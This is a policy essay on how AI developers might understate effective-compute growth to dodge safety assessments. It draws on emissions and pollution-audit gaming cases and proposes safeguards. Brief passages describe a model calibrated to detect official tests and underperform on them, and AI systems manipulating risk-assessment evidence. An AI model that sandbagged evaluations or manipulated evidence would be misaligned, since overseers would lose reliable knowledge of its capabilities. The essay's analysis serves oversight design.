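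Everyone else bore the loss from the missing emission cuts, estimated at $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014, at $40 per tonne of CO2. The benefit to buyers is less certain than the gap, because the simulations assume that an honest manufacturer would comply by selling a different mix of cars. If manufacturers could have complied more cheaply with better engines, buyers would have gained less from the gaming.

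In the model, a manufacturer whose rivals are all honest gains roughly three times as much from gaming the test with the CO2 limits in force as without them. A company that would have been content with accurate figures before 2007 therefore came under much more pressure to game the test afterwards.

### Fuel meters in every new car

Since 2021, the EU has required new cars with combustion engines to record their own fuel consumption and mileage. Garages read the data during servicing, and since 2023 inspectors have also collected it during periodic tests, unless the owner objects. This gives regulators fuel consumption figures that a carmaker can't improve by specially preparing a car for a laboratory test.

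Díaz and colleagues analysed data for about 8 million cars. For ordinary petrol and diesel cars, including hybrids that can't be plugged in, the gap was 18% in 2021 and 19% in 2023. For plug-in hybrids it grew from 265% to 401%, so a car with an official figure of 30 g/km would typically emit about 150 on the road. The 2023 figures are less certain because the data by then covered at most about a sixth of newly registered cars.

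The plug-in gap comes mainly from an assumption in the official calculation about how much of the distance people drive on electricity. Because the assumption is part of the regulation, a manufacturer can follow every rule, report the result truthfully and still get an official figure that is about a fifth of the CO2 the car emits. The EU plans to adjust the assumption in 2027.

Between 2018 and 2023, the average official emissions of new cars fell by 28%, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that their on-road emissions fell by 15%. Most of the on-road reduction came from electric cars. Among new cars excluding zero-emission models, the official average fell by 16% and the estimated on-road average fell by 1%.

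The meters don't yet affect whether a manufacturer meets its limit. The law requires the Commission to assess by the end of 2026 whether it could start adjusting each manufacturer's results in 2030 to stop the gap between laboratory and road emissions from growing. ICCT wants the adjustment to begin as early as 2027, by lowering the targets of manufacturers whose gap has grown. Under such a rule, a carmaker whose cars improved by 5% in the laboratory but not on the road would have to make up the difference later.

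### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen falsified its results by installing software that detected when a diesel car was undergoing an official test and switched the exhaust controls fully on. In normal driving the software turned them down, and the car emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs. Such software, called a defeat device, was illegal in both the United States and Europe.

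The fraud came to light because researchers measured emissions on the road. ICCT commissioned a team at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars fitted with portable instruments, and in 2014 the team reported that the two Volkswagens emitted many times the American limit. Neither ICCT nor the university was looking for fraud. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a software update, but California's regulator tested the updated cars and found they still emitted too much. The company admitted to using the device in September 2015, after American regulators had threatened to withhold approval for its next models.

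About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017 and paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. By 2020 the scandal had cost the company more than €30 billion in fines, compensation, repairs and buybacks.

Investigators could find the device in the car's software once they knew where to look, and the rules prohibited it on any reading. A car with taped seams and over-inflated tyres still complied with the test as written, so regulators had no comparable case against the manufacturers, even though the European Court of Auditors (2024) found that new cars' CO2 emissions had fallen only in the laboratory before 2020. The EU dealt with the taping and over-inflation by replacing the test.

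## Factories in Gujarat and the auditors they paid

European carmakers paid the outside facilities that tested their cars, but many other allowances also lowered the results, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the payment. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on a similar conflict of interest in Gujarat, a state in western India. The researchers changed the pollution audit arrangements for about half of a group of factories, then compared the auditors' figures with independent measurements.

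### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced a yearly environmental audit for factories with high pollution potential. Each factory in the category studied hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and boiler fumes, and sent their readings to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

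The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The board could withdraw the certificate of an auditor that filed false readings, and could cut off water and electricity to a factory that filed no audit.

Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped at least some of the measurements. Factories could shop around for a favourable report, so auditors won business by being known as lenient. The board thought the reports were too inaccurate to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

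### The new system

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new audit system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers chose each factory's auditor at random. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the average cost of an audit and left a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges also made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually about ten days after the auditor's visit. Duflo and colleagues call these repeat measurements backchecks.

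In the second year they added pay for accuracy. For each pollutant they calculated

gap = (auditor's reading − backcheck reading) / standard deviation of the backcheck readings

and averaged the gaps to score each audit firm. A firm whose readings all matched the backchecks would score zero. The most accurate half of the firms earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

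To learn how much factories under the old system really polluted, the researchers also sent the same colleges to a sample of them near the end of the second year. They did not warn the auditors or give the results to the board. About six months after the last audits, they measured pollution again at 408 factories in both groups.

### Reports just below the limit

The results are clearest for suspended particulates, which are fine solid matter in the boiler fumes. The legal limit for them was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The table covers factories under the old system.

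| Particulate reading | Auditors' reports | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Below 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |

A cluster of readings just below a limit can have an innocent explanation. Factories might clean up only as much as the law requires, or the regulator might have set a limit that most factories could just meet. In either case the backchecks would have clustered there too, but they did not. The researchers could rule out these explanations only because they had the backchecks. An outsider who sees an AI developer report an increase just under its trigger has no second reading to compare it with.

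Across all pollutants, 56% of backchecks were within the legal limits, but the auditors reported compliance for nearly 85% of the same readings. The researchers use the difference of 29 percentage points as their measure of false reports of compliance.

Some of that difference might not be the auditors' fault. Factories knew the date of an audit in advance but not the date of a backcheck, so a factory could have run its filters for the auditor and switched them off afterwards. The auditor's low reading would have been accurate that day. But this possibility doesn't easily explain why so many readings fell in the narrow band below the limit, or why auditors charged too little to pay for the measurements.

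### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but some continued. Auditors still put 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, while only 14% of backcheck readings fell there.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported higher pollution at factories under the new system, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining it. The evidence is weaker when the comparison also adjusts for true pollution, as measured by backchecks. The difference within firms stays about as large, but chance alone would produce one at least that large about 12% of the time.

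The factories also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be chance. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts.

The board's penalties probably explain this, because a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an accurate report. The board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was more than ten times the limit.

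The size of the fall depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks the fall from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argue against the cap because these factories had records of violations and their other readings were also far above average.

### Changes that came as a package

Because all the factories in the new system got the same package, the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue persuasively that the changes depend on one another, although the experiment didn't test this. They reason that auditors could collect the higher pay without doing the work if nobody checked it. If factories still chose their auditors, a lenient auditor would keep winning business despite the backchecks. A randomly assigned auditor who earned only 24,000 rupees couldn't afford to take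 the measurements.

There is weaker evidence about two of the changes. When pay for accuracy began in 2010, reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, after falling through the previous year. Since every auditor in the new system got the offer at the same time, anything else that changed for them that season could have caused the rise. Auditors who had recently been backchecked at an old-system factory also became more accurate at other old-system factories, perhaps because they realised they might be checked there too.

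The results therefore support both taking the choice and payment of the auditor away from the factory and checking the auditor's work. They don't show that a central fund or random assignment would be enough on its own. India has since adopted random assignment in national rules, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* adds that auditors may not audit projects in which they have personal, financial or professional links. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, in Law and Other Things, argues that remaining gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

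The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors. A client can also influence an assigned measurer by giving it other business. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 working paper, studies Chinese cities that gave contracts to the outside firms assigned to run their air monitors. It finds a clear drop in air pollution around the time a city signed such a contract.

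### Monitoring days on a public calendar

A factory that knows when someone will measure its pollution can pollute less that day, even if the measurer is honest. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) studied this in the United States, where the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many monitoring sites measure particulates only every sixth day, which cuts the yearly cost of a site from $41,000 to $21,000. The EPA publishes the schedule before each year begins. Counties that fail the air standards face stricter rules for their factories and can lose federal highway money.

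Zou used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to estimate particulates around 1,193 of these sites. The air had 1.6% more particulates on unmonitored days than on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Ordinary weekly habits can't explain the gap, because monitoring every six days falls on a different day of the week each time. Zou detected no gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared when a six-day site closed.

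The gap was larger than average when a county was at risk of failing. It was over 7% if the county's particulates in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and there was no gap if they had been well within the limit.

A 7% gap can hide a violation near the limit. If five days in six are 7% dirtier than the monitored day, the true average is (1 + 5 × 1.07)/6 = 1.058 times the recorded one. Assuming that pollution at ground level changes in proportion to the satellite measure, a county that recorded 14.6 micrograms would have had about 15.5. But the legal test uses a three-year average, so a few such months would matter only in a county already close to failing.

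After a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored and changed little on the others. Polluters therefore seem to have cut emissions on monitored days without making up for it later in the cycle.

The satellite data can't show who did this. Zou's most direct evidence points to local governments, which issue warnings on high-pollution days asking residents to drive less and save energy. They were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day, or about 100 extra warnings among the 6,232 he studied. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product factories, which usually run well below capacity and could easily reschedule production. This is only a correlation, and Zou doesn't show that anyone at a factory or in government consulted the monitoring calendar. The satellite also measures particulates indirectly, from one pass each morning over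 the whole column of air.

Random dates might not prevent gaming, because local staff have to collect and replace the filters by hand and could leak the dates. More frequent measurement looks more promising. Around sites that measured every third day, the gap was under 0.3% and could have been due to chance, although Zou still found signs of gaming at the sites far from a daily monitor.

Local governments that run pollution monitors may also be able to avoid a bad reading by not taking one. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested whether monitors shut down when local governments issued pollution alerts based on their own forecasts. Among more than 1,300 monitors, it found clusters that did so in 14 metropolitan areas.

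### Chinese power plants and the satellite

Continuous measurement leaves no days unmonitored, but whoever runs the instruments can still alter or omit the data. Many Chinese coal power plants have instruments in their chimneys that record sulphur dioxide every hour, and since late 2013 the plants have had to publish the readings online. In July 2014 the government cut the legal limit from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most areas, and to 50 in heavily polluted and populous "key regions".

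*Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the plants' reports with readings from a NASA satellite. The data covered 256 plants in four provinces. The satellite can't separate plants that are close together, so the comparison includes only 35 plants, each accounting for at least half of the coal power capacity within 35 kilometres.

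The table gives the changes after the deadline at these isolated plants, converted from the study's logarithmic estimates into ordinary percentages.

| Area | New limit | Change in plants' reports | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other regions | 200 | −28% | −19% |
| Key regions | 50 | −40% | about 0% |

Outside the key regions, the satellite data broadly match the plants' reports. The satellite measured a smaller fall, which is not surprising because it also picks up sulphur dioxide from other sources. When Karplus and colleagues looked only at the most isolated plants there, the two falls were almost equal. In the key regions, plants reported a larger fall than those elsewhere, but the satellite detected none.

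Karplus and colleagues say this suggests misreporting and that manipulation is plausible. Plants in the key regions also tended to report much better compliance after gaps in their data, which averaged 19 days. Penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than those for breaking the limit. But many plants can't have faked compliance, since reported compliance in the key regions fell from 100% to about 50% once the new limit applied.

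A plant could also have reported accurate figures while shifting production to boilers that had no instruments. Extra pollution from neighbouring factories could also have hidden a real fall in emissions. The researchers found no sign of such an increase in the neighbouring factories' reports, but those factories measured their own emissions too.

The main caveat is that the result for the key regions comes from only 190 monthly observations, probably from about seven plants. Judging by the study's standard errors, the reported fall could be between about 4% and 62%, and the satellite result is compatible with a range from a 17% fall to a 22% rise. A modest real reduction would fit both ranges.

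A satellite reading this imprecise can't prove that a particular plant falsified its data, but the plant can't alter the reading. Karplus and colleagues suggest using such comparisons to alert officials to major cases of manipulation. They also recommend penalizing false data more heavily and putting instruments on every operating boiler, so that plants can't move their pollution to an unmeasured chimney.

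## What the cases share and how serious the risk is

In all these cases, somebody with an interest in the result took the measurement or paid the person who took it. The cases differ in how well anybody else could check it. In the table's last column, "only possible" means that the rules leave room for understatement but nobody has shown or inferred any. (For the car CO2 baseline, carmakers gained by overstating.)

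| Case | What the measurement covers | Who chooses the baseline or method | Independent reading | Penalty for a false report | Understatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company triggers at 2×, 4× and 6× | Growth in effective compute | Developer | None | None in the policies | Only possible |
| Anthropic's doubled-progress test | Rate of AI progress and its cause | Developer | Public benchmarks for the rate, none for the cause | None in the policy | Only possible |
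| EU AI Act | Training compute | Law sets the threshold, developer counts | Commission can demand records | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Only possible |
| JPMorgan, 2012 | Possible trading losses | Bank | Later losses | Regulators' orders, lost pay | Shown, motive partly inferred |
| Large banks | Risk of loans and trades | Bank, with its supervisor's approval | Later defaults and losses | Higher capital charge, or losing the right to use the model | Shown on average, motive inferred |
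| Car CO2 baseline, 2020 | Emissions in the new test relative to the old | Law sets the formula, carmaker declares the values | Supervised measurements | None for a high value | Overstatement shown, motive inferred |
| Old car CO2 test | Emissions in the laboratory | Law sets the test, carmaker prepares the car | Drivers' fuel records | None if the test rules allowed the method | Shown on average |
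| Volkswagen | Nitrogen oxides | Law sets the test | Measurements on the road | Over €30 billion in total costs | Falsification shown |
| Gujarat factories | Air and water pollution | Law sets the limits, factory chooses the auditor | Repeat measurements | Auditor can lose its certificate | Shown |
| Chinese power plants | Sulphur dioxide | Law sets the limit, plant runs the instruments | Satellite | Historically lower than for breaking the limit | Inferred |

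Whenever researchers or regulators showed understatement, they had a second measurement to compare with the report. Nobody outside the companies has one for effective compute, so the lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that developers measure honestly. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer has understated an increase. Finding no understatement should lower that estimate only to 28% if outsiders would detect one such understatement in ten, but to 4% if they would detect nine in ten.

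The table also can't show how common understatement is, because researchers tend to publish, and regulators tend to investigate, where they find something wrong. The older cases are good evidence that companies with a motive and some discretion sometimes report favourable figures, but they can't be used to estimate how likely it is that any one AI developer has done so.

### Why effective compute is harder to check

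Effective compute has no true value to discover, whereas a car emits a definite amount of CO2 on a given trip, which two good instruments should agree on, and borrowers eventually repay their loans or default. Measuring effective compute means comparing a model with a training run that nobody carried out, so the result depends on which older method the measurer imagines scaling up. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a trend in efficiency is meaningful only if the measurer names a fixed reference algorithm.

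An auditor with full access could still repeat the developer's calculation, which would catch a falsified number or an error like the one in JPMorgan's spreadsheet. But if the developer had picked a favourable baseline, the auditor would get the same favourable result. An auditor who used another baseline and got 5 instead of 3.5 would show only that two defensible methods give different results. JPMorgan's controller had the same difficulty with the traders' valuations before the recorded calls became known.

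Public data can narrow the range a little. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looks for later models that match an earlier leading model's ability with less training compute. The developer does not choose the method, but the comparison requires a compute figure for both models, and the data were too sparse to analyse whether efficiency gains depend on scale.

Developers also have a stronger incentive to understate effective compute than training compute. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a newsletter article from 2024, points out that training compute is a cost, so developers want to use less of it even without regulation. Using less can also keep them below a legal threshold like the EU's. Effective compute is closer to what developers are trying to increase, and the only honest way to stay below an effective-compute trigger is to build a weaker model.

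### What a delay costs and how long it lasts

Anthropic's finances give a rough idea of the money involved. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi on the company's filing to go public, puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. Delaying a new model by a month for tests would cost far less than that, because customers keep paying for existing models. If the delay cost 5% of a month's revenue, the company would lose $280 million. A bad test result could cost more by lowering the company's valuation. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, 1% of which is $20 billion.

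The voluntary policies set no fine that would offset such gains. If a law punished a false effective-compute figure as heavily as the EU can punish a false compute count, the maximum fine at Anthropic's revenue would be about $2 billion. That would deter a company that cared only about the $280 million if it put its chance of paying the maximum above about 14%.

Understatement delays an assessment by less time than the money involved might suggest. In the worked example, the choice of exponent alone could lower the result by a factor of 1.6. By the delay formula, that would postpone the assessment by about 2.6 months if effective compute grows ninefold a year, and by 1.3 months if it grows 81-fold, the rate Anthropic uses to illustrate doubled progress.

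Faster progress shortens the delay but still makes a late test more worrying, because some safety work takes the same time however fast the models improve. In the six months a developer might need to meet a higher security standard, effective compute would triple if it grew ninefold a year, and would rise ninefold if it grew 81-fold a year. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic has warned investors of a similar problem, acknowledging that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

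Most late assessments would do no harm, because most would find nothing that called for stronger safeguards. If a developer's models crossed one capability threshold every two years, at a random moment, a 2.6-month window would include a crossing about 11% of the time. In those cases, the developer could be using or selling a model without the protections its own policy required.

### Public claims of large gains

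Unlike polluters, AI developers have a reason to report high figures, because their customers and investors pay for rapid progress. In thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed.

Such a company may want to announce large efficiency gains, and the announcement could reveal that a small internal figure is too low. But the two figures can be compared only if they cover the same period and use the same baseline. Suppose a developer tells investors that its training methods are ten times as efficient as they were two years ago. If the gains came steadily, methods improved 1.8-fold in the last six months. If the last fully tested model is six months old and training compute has doubled since then, effective compute has risen 3.6-fold, which is below a fourfold trigger.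 Both efficiency figures are accurate, so the developer can announce the tenfold gain and still skip the assessment.

The two incentives also conflict only if someone outside the company can see both numbers. Anthropic's 2025 policy did not require it to publish the effective-compute figure, so the company could have kept a low figure private while marketing the model as a major advance.

Public claims are a better safeguard against falsification. If a company told investors that effective compute had grown sixfold since its last model, but recorded 3.5-fold growth by the same method for its safety policy, an investigator who found both figures would have strong evidence that one was false. Misleading investors in a share offering can bring lawsuits, so the company could not easily dismiss the larger figure as marketing.

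Developers have also announced damaging safety findings at bad times for their business. In November 2026, shortly before its shares were due to go on sale, Anthropic said that it had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item that relays a Financial Times report. A company determined to stay below its own thresholds would probably have waited, although some investors might welcome a sign of powerful models. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI held back a new model after it did poorly in safety tests. Both cases are evidence of good faith, but the companies had already looked for a problem, and the point of understating effective compute is to avoid having to do so.

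### Outside tests and unreleased models

Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test it. They can't use their results to check an effective-compute figure that the developer never published, but they may find a dangerous ability that the developer missed. This limits how long a skipped assessment can do damage. METR relied partly on the lack of alarming reports from public use when it agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low.

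A developer might try to weaken these tests as well. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which examines how companies could avoid the EU's rules, describes calibrating a model to underperform on benchmarks and compares this to Volkswagen's cheating. The model would still have to perform well for customers, so it would need to recognise official tests, as Volkswagen's software did, and underperform only on those. Testers could change their questions to catch it.

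Outside tests help much less with models that a developer keeps to itself. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause probably reduces the risk of misuse by the public, but it also means that most outside researchers can't test those models and depend more on what the company writes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on how it covers unreleased models, and refers to one of the models it assesses only as "Model 2". Outsiders who don't know which model this is can hardly compare it with its predecessor.

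### Staff objections and other tests

Employees can see things that outsiders can't. Anthropic's 2025 policy let them report possible breaches anonymously and required the Responsible Scaling Officer to tell the board promptly about any that posed material risk. In March 2026 the company published an updated reporting policy with more channels, protection against retaliation, and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

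These channels are most useful when somebody has clearly broken a rule. An employee who sees a colleague change a 5 to a 3.5 knows what to report, but one who sees the team choose a recent baseline for sensible technical reasons may see nothing to report, and may be right. The 2025 policy also promised to share summaries of capability reports with ordinary staff, but the company wrote those reports only after a comprehensive assessment. If a low figure prevented the assessment, most employees would have had no summary to read. At JPMorgan, many people knew the new model would bring the traders back under their limit, and none of them stopped it.

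Other tests offer better protection, because they don't depend on anyone accusing a colleague. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic also planned to test whether models could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, and to assess their hacking abilities separately. The Responsible Scaling Officer could order an assessment of a model that was still below the trigger. If a model fell just short of a capability threshold, the officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. A developer that wanted to hide a dangerous model would have had to get low results on several different measures, or persuade the officer to ignore the high ones.

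This is the strongest reason to think a single understated figure would rarely lead to disaster, but it is weaker than it looks because the same company runs all the tests and their errors may be related. A team that is poor at drawing out a model's abilities will get low scores for software, hacking and effective compute alike.

### Rules that the developer can rewrite

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and it describes the latest as a voluntary framework. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, but he accepts that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself more firmly.

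Critics see a company's freedom to change its own policy as part of the danger. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the policy rests on trust because Anthropic can change it at any time, and calls it a plan of action instead of a set of commitments. But this freedom also gives companies less need to understate efficiency gains, since they can openly remove a trigger they find inconvenient, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all did. Anthropic also logs its changes, so readers can see what it removed.

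Removing a trigger is slower and more embarrassing than choosing a favourable baseline. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, changes went to the board, and version 3.0 drew public complaints that the company had broken promises people relied on. Switching baselines might take an afternoon and go unnoticed. Being able to rewrite the rules therefore reduces the pressure to understate efficiency gains for a company that expects to keep crossing a trigger, but it helps much less in the week before a launch.

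GovAI notes that companies' voluntary frameworks have served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for laws in California and New York. A loosely defined measurement might do little harm in a company policy but considerably more if a legislature copied it.

The risk from understated effective compute seems to have been modest in late 2026, mainly because no leading developer still had a numerical trigger based on it. Developers still have the same incentives, but these now apply to broader judgments, such as whether a model is "significantly more capable" or whether AI has doubled the pace of research. Outsiders can check those judgments even less easily than a fourfold increase in effective compute.

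### Conditions that would make it more serious

A binding effective-compute law would make falsification riskier for developers by penalizing it, but it could also give them more reason to understate efficiency gains. They could no longer remove an inconvenient trigger, and crossing it might bring heavier duties. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) lists capability evaluations, reporting and incident monitoring among the duties that legal compute thresholds are meant to bring. Developers would probably falsify less and more often choose whichever permitted methods favor them. European carmakers responded to binding CO2 limits in much the same way, using allowances in the test that the rules did not forbid.

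A single sharp trigger makes understating more tempting because a small change in the result can remove the whole obligation. Lowering an increase from 4.1 to 3.9 takes an adjustment of only 5%, which ordinary technical choices could easily produce. In Gujarat, where the legal limit was equally sharp, auditors placed most particulate readings just below it.

Without a calendar limit like Anthropic's six-month condition, the developer can repeat the adjustment with the next model. If the policy also compares each model only with the previous one, the developer may never have to do the assessment.

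Long internal use before release may matter most, because outsiders can't test a model during the period when it could be speeding up work on its successors. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a developer that keeps a model to itself for six months could have a successor with three times as much effective compute by the time outsiders see the first model. CBS News reports Anthropic's warning that models could pass flaws on to future models in ways that are hard to detect. Anthropic's current policy also considers a future in which AI systems do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and might manipulate the evidence. A developer could then understate its progress even if all its staff wanted an accurate figure.

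## Safeguards against understatement

By the time a developer makes most of the choices that affect its effective-compute figure, it already has some idea of the result. Rules that require it to choose earlier are easy to follow and would prevent much of the selection of methods for the result they give. These rules work less well against a developer that plans ahead, so other safeguards have to take some choices away from the developer or let outsiders check them.

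### Rules for taking the measurement

A regulator could require the developer to fix its baseline, datasets and weights before training and file a dated copy. In the worked example, weights of 60/40 for coding and science gave 4.16, and equal weights gave 3.92. A developer that had to choose the weights before training would not have known which would give the lower figure. The developer could also file its scaling law before training, because the exponent describes the old method and doesn't depend on the new model. Fixing the exponent matters more than fixing the weights, since raising it from 0.05 to 0.07 lowered the result from 5.3 to 3.3.

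The rule is somewhat rigid. If a dataset becomes too easy or leaks into the training data, the developer needs a permitted way to replace it. The rule also doesn't prevent choices that predictably lower the result. For example, a developer that plans to train mostly on code can guess that coding will improve most, and give science more weight from the start. Someone else should therefore approve the plan.

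When a developer changes its method, it should report both the old and new results, and the higher one should count until the next full assessment. A switch from 60/40 to equal weights would appear as 4.16 and 3.92, and the 4.16 would trigger the assessment. Under a similar rule, JPMorgan's traders would have stayed over their limit in January 2012, when a new model put them back under it. However, the developer would have to keep old code and tests working, and an obsolete method may give a high figure that nobody believes. A developer could also avoid the rule by calling a change a bug fix, so an auditor would need to see every version of the calculation.

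If the upper end of the uncertainty range triggers the assessment, a developer gains nothing by picking a low value within that range. Suppose the developer's best estimate of the exponent is 0.065, which gives a 3.6-fold increase, but it can't rule out anything from 0.060 to 0.070. The increase could be anywhere from 3.3-fold to 4.01-fold, so the developer has to do the assessment. It can avoid unnecessary assessments by measuring more precisely.

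Under this rule, wide ranges lead to more frequent assessments. If the upper end is always twice the best estimate, a fourfold trigger works like a twofold one, and a developer whose effective compute grows ninefold a year must do an assessment every 3.8 months instead of every 7.6. A developer could defeat the rule by reporting too narrow a range, so the rule has to list the sources of error that the range must cover, such as tuning and the choice of text.

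Comparing each model with the last fully tested one stops a developer from avoiding the trigger through small steps, as in the chain of 1.9-fold releases. If the developer also measured checkpoints, it would notice during training that the third model had passed the fourfold threshold. The rule must name the exact saved copy that serves as the baseline, because comparing against a later, improved version would give a lower figure. A developer could still reset the baseline with a hurried assessment, so the rule needs a minimum standard for what counts as a full test.

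A calendar limit protects against every kind of understatement, because the date doesn't depend on the developer's calculations. At ninefold annual growth, a developer that always reported half the true increase would test every 11.4 months, and a six-month limit would shorten that interval to six months. But Anthropic found that short intervals led to rushed evaluations, and developers can easily plan around a fixed date. A developer could finish its strongest model the week after the deadline, much as American polluters seem to have cut emissions only on monitored days. An occasional assessment on a random date would make this harder. The numerical trigger is still necessary to catch sudden jumps between assessments.

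### A default efficiency gain

A regulator could set a floor for effective compute, like the output floor for banks, by assuming that efficiency rises at a default rate, say threefold a year, unless the developer proves a lower one. If the invented model has twice the training compute of the last fully tested model and comes eight months later, then

floor = 2 × 3^(8/12) = 4.16

The developer has to do the assessment even if its own calculation gives 3.5 or 2.8. If its own figure is above the floor, that figure counts instead. Choosing a favourable exponent or set of weights no longer helps the developer avoid the assessment, because the floor uses only training compute and the date, both of which an auditor can check against records.

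The table shows how soon the floor reaches four with a default of threefold a year.

| New model's training compute, relative to the last fully tested model | Months until the floor reaches 4 |
|---|---|
| 1× | 15.1 |
| 2× | 7.6 |
| 3× | 3.1 |
| 4× | 0 |

The floor depends heavily on the default rate, and published estimates of yearly efficiency gains run from about 1.3-fold to tenfold. The floor for the invented model would be 3.3 with Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 2.1, 3.97 (just short of the trigger) with Ho and colleagues' 2.8, and 9.3 with Epoch AI's best guess of ten. Developers would lobby for a low default, but a regulator that sets one rate for everybody once a year can't adjust it to keep a particular model under the trigger the week before its launch.

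The rule is hardest on a developer whose methods have not improved. If the invented developer had doubled its compute and changed nothing else, its true increase would be a factor of 2.0, but it would still have to do a full assessment, which would take about a month on the schedule Anthropic aimed for in 2025. A developer that used the same code and data can prove this easily by showing both versions to an auditor. One that changed many things and gained nothing would have to train models of several sizes with both the old and new methods and show that the results match. The assessment might take less work than those tests, and small runs might still miss a gain that appears only at scale.

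That seems acceptable for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, since a mistake leads to only one unnecessary round of tests. The burden would be greater for a small company far behind the leaders, so a regulator could exempt developers whose models score well below the best ones on public benchmarks.

The floor's main weakness is that it lets a developer prove a lower gain, and the developer could offer its favourable baseline as the proof. The developer should have to prove the gain with the method it filed before training, and do the assessment on time unless an independent reviewer has already accepted the proof. A developer might also underreport its compute. Reporting 1.9 times the earlier model's compute instead of 2 times lowers the floor to 3.95.

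The floor also lags if real efficiency gains are faster than the default. If compute grows 3.5-fold and efficiency tenfold a year, true effective compute quadruples in 4.7 months, but the floor takes 7.1 months to do so. A developer could then delay the assessment by up to 2.4 months, no matter how low a figure it reported.

### Later comparisons and outside reviewers

Once a model is public, outsiders can test it and estimate how far it has advanced beyond the last fully tested model. A regulator could compare these estimates with the developer's reported figures, much as supervisors compare a bank's value-at-risk with its later losses. If the developer's figures were repeatedly too low, the regulator would scale up its later figures by a multiplier. The multiplier should equal the average ratio of outside estimates to reported figures, without the cap that makes large understatements profitable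 for banks. If that ratio were 1.4, a reported 3.0 would count as 4.2.

This check would be slow because a developer might release only two leading models a year, whereas a bank produces about 250 daily results. If outside estimates are noisy and an honest developer's figure is equally likely to be above or below them, three low figures in a row would happen by chance one time in eight, and five in a row about 3% of the time. Collecting five results would take two and a half years.

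The outside testers would also have to convert benchmark scores into a multiple of compute, which involves some of the same disputed choices. They could not test models that the developer keeps to itself. The comparison would be most useful for exposing a large and persistent understatement.

An outside reviewer could examine the measurement much sooner. An AI regulator could assign reviewers from an approved list and pay them from a levy on developers, much like the audit system that cut false reports in Gujarat. The developer could ask for redactions to protect its secrets, but it couldn't veto publication.

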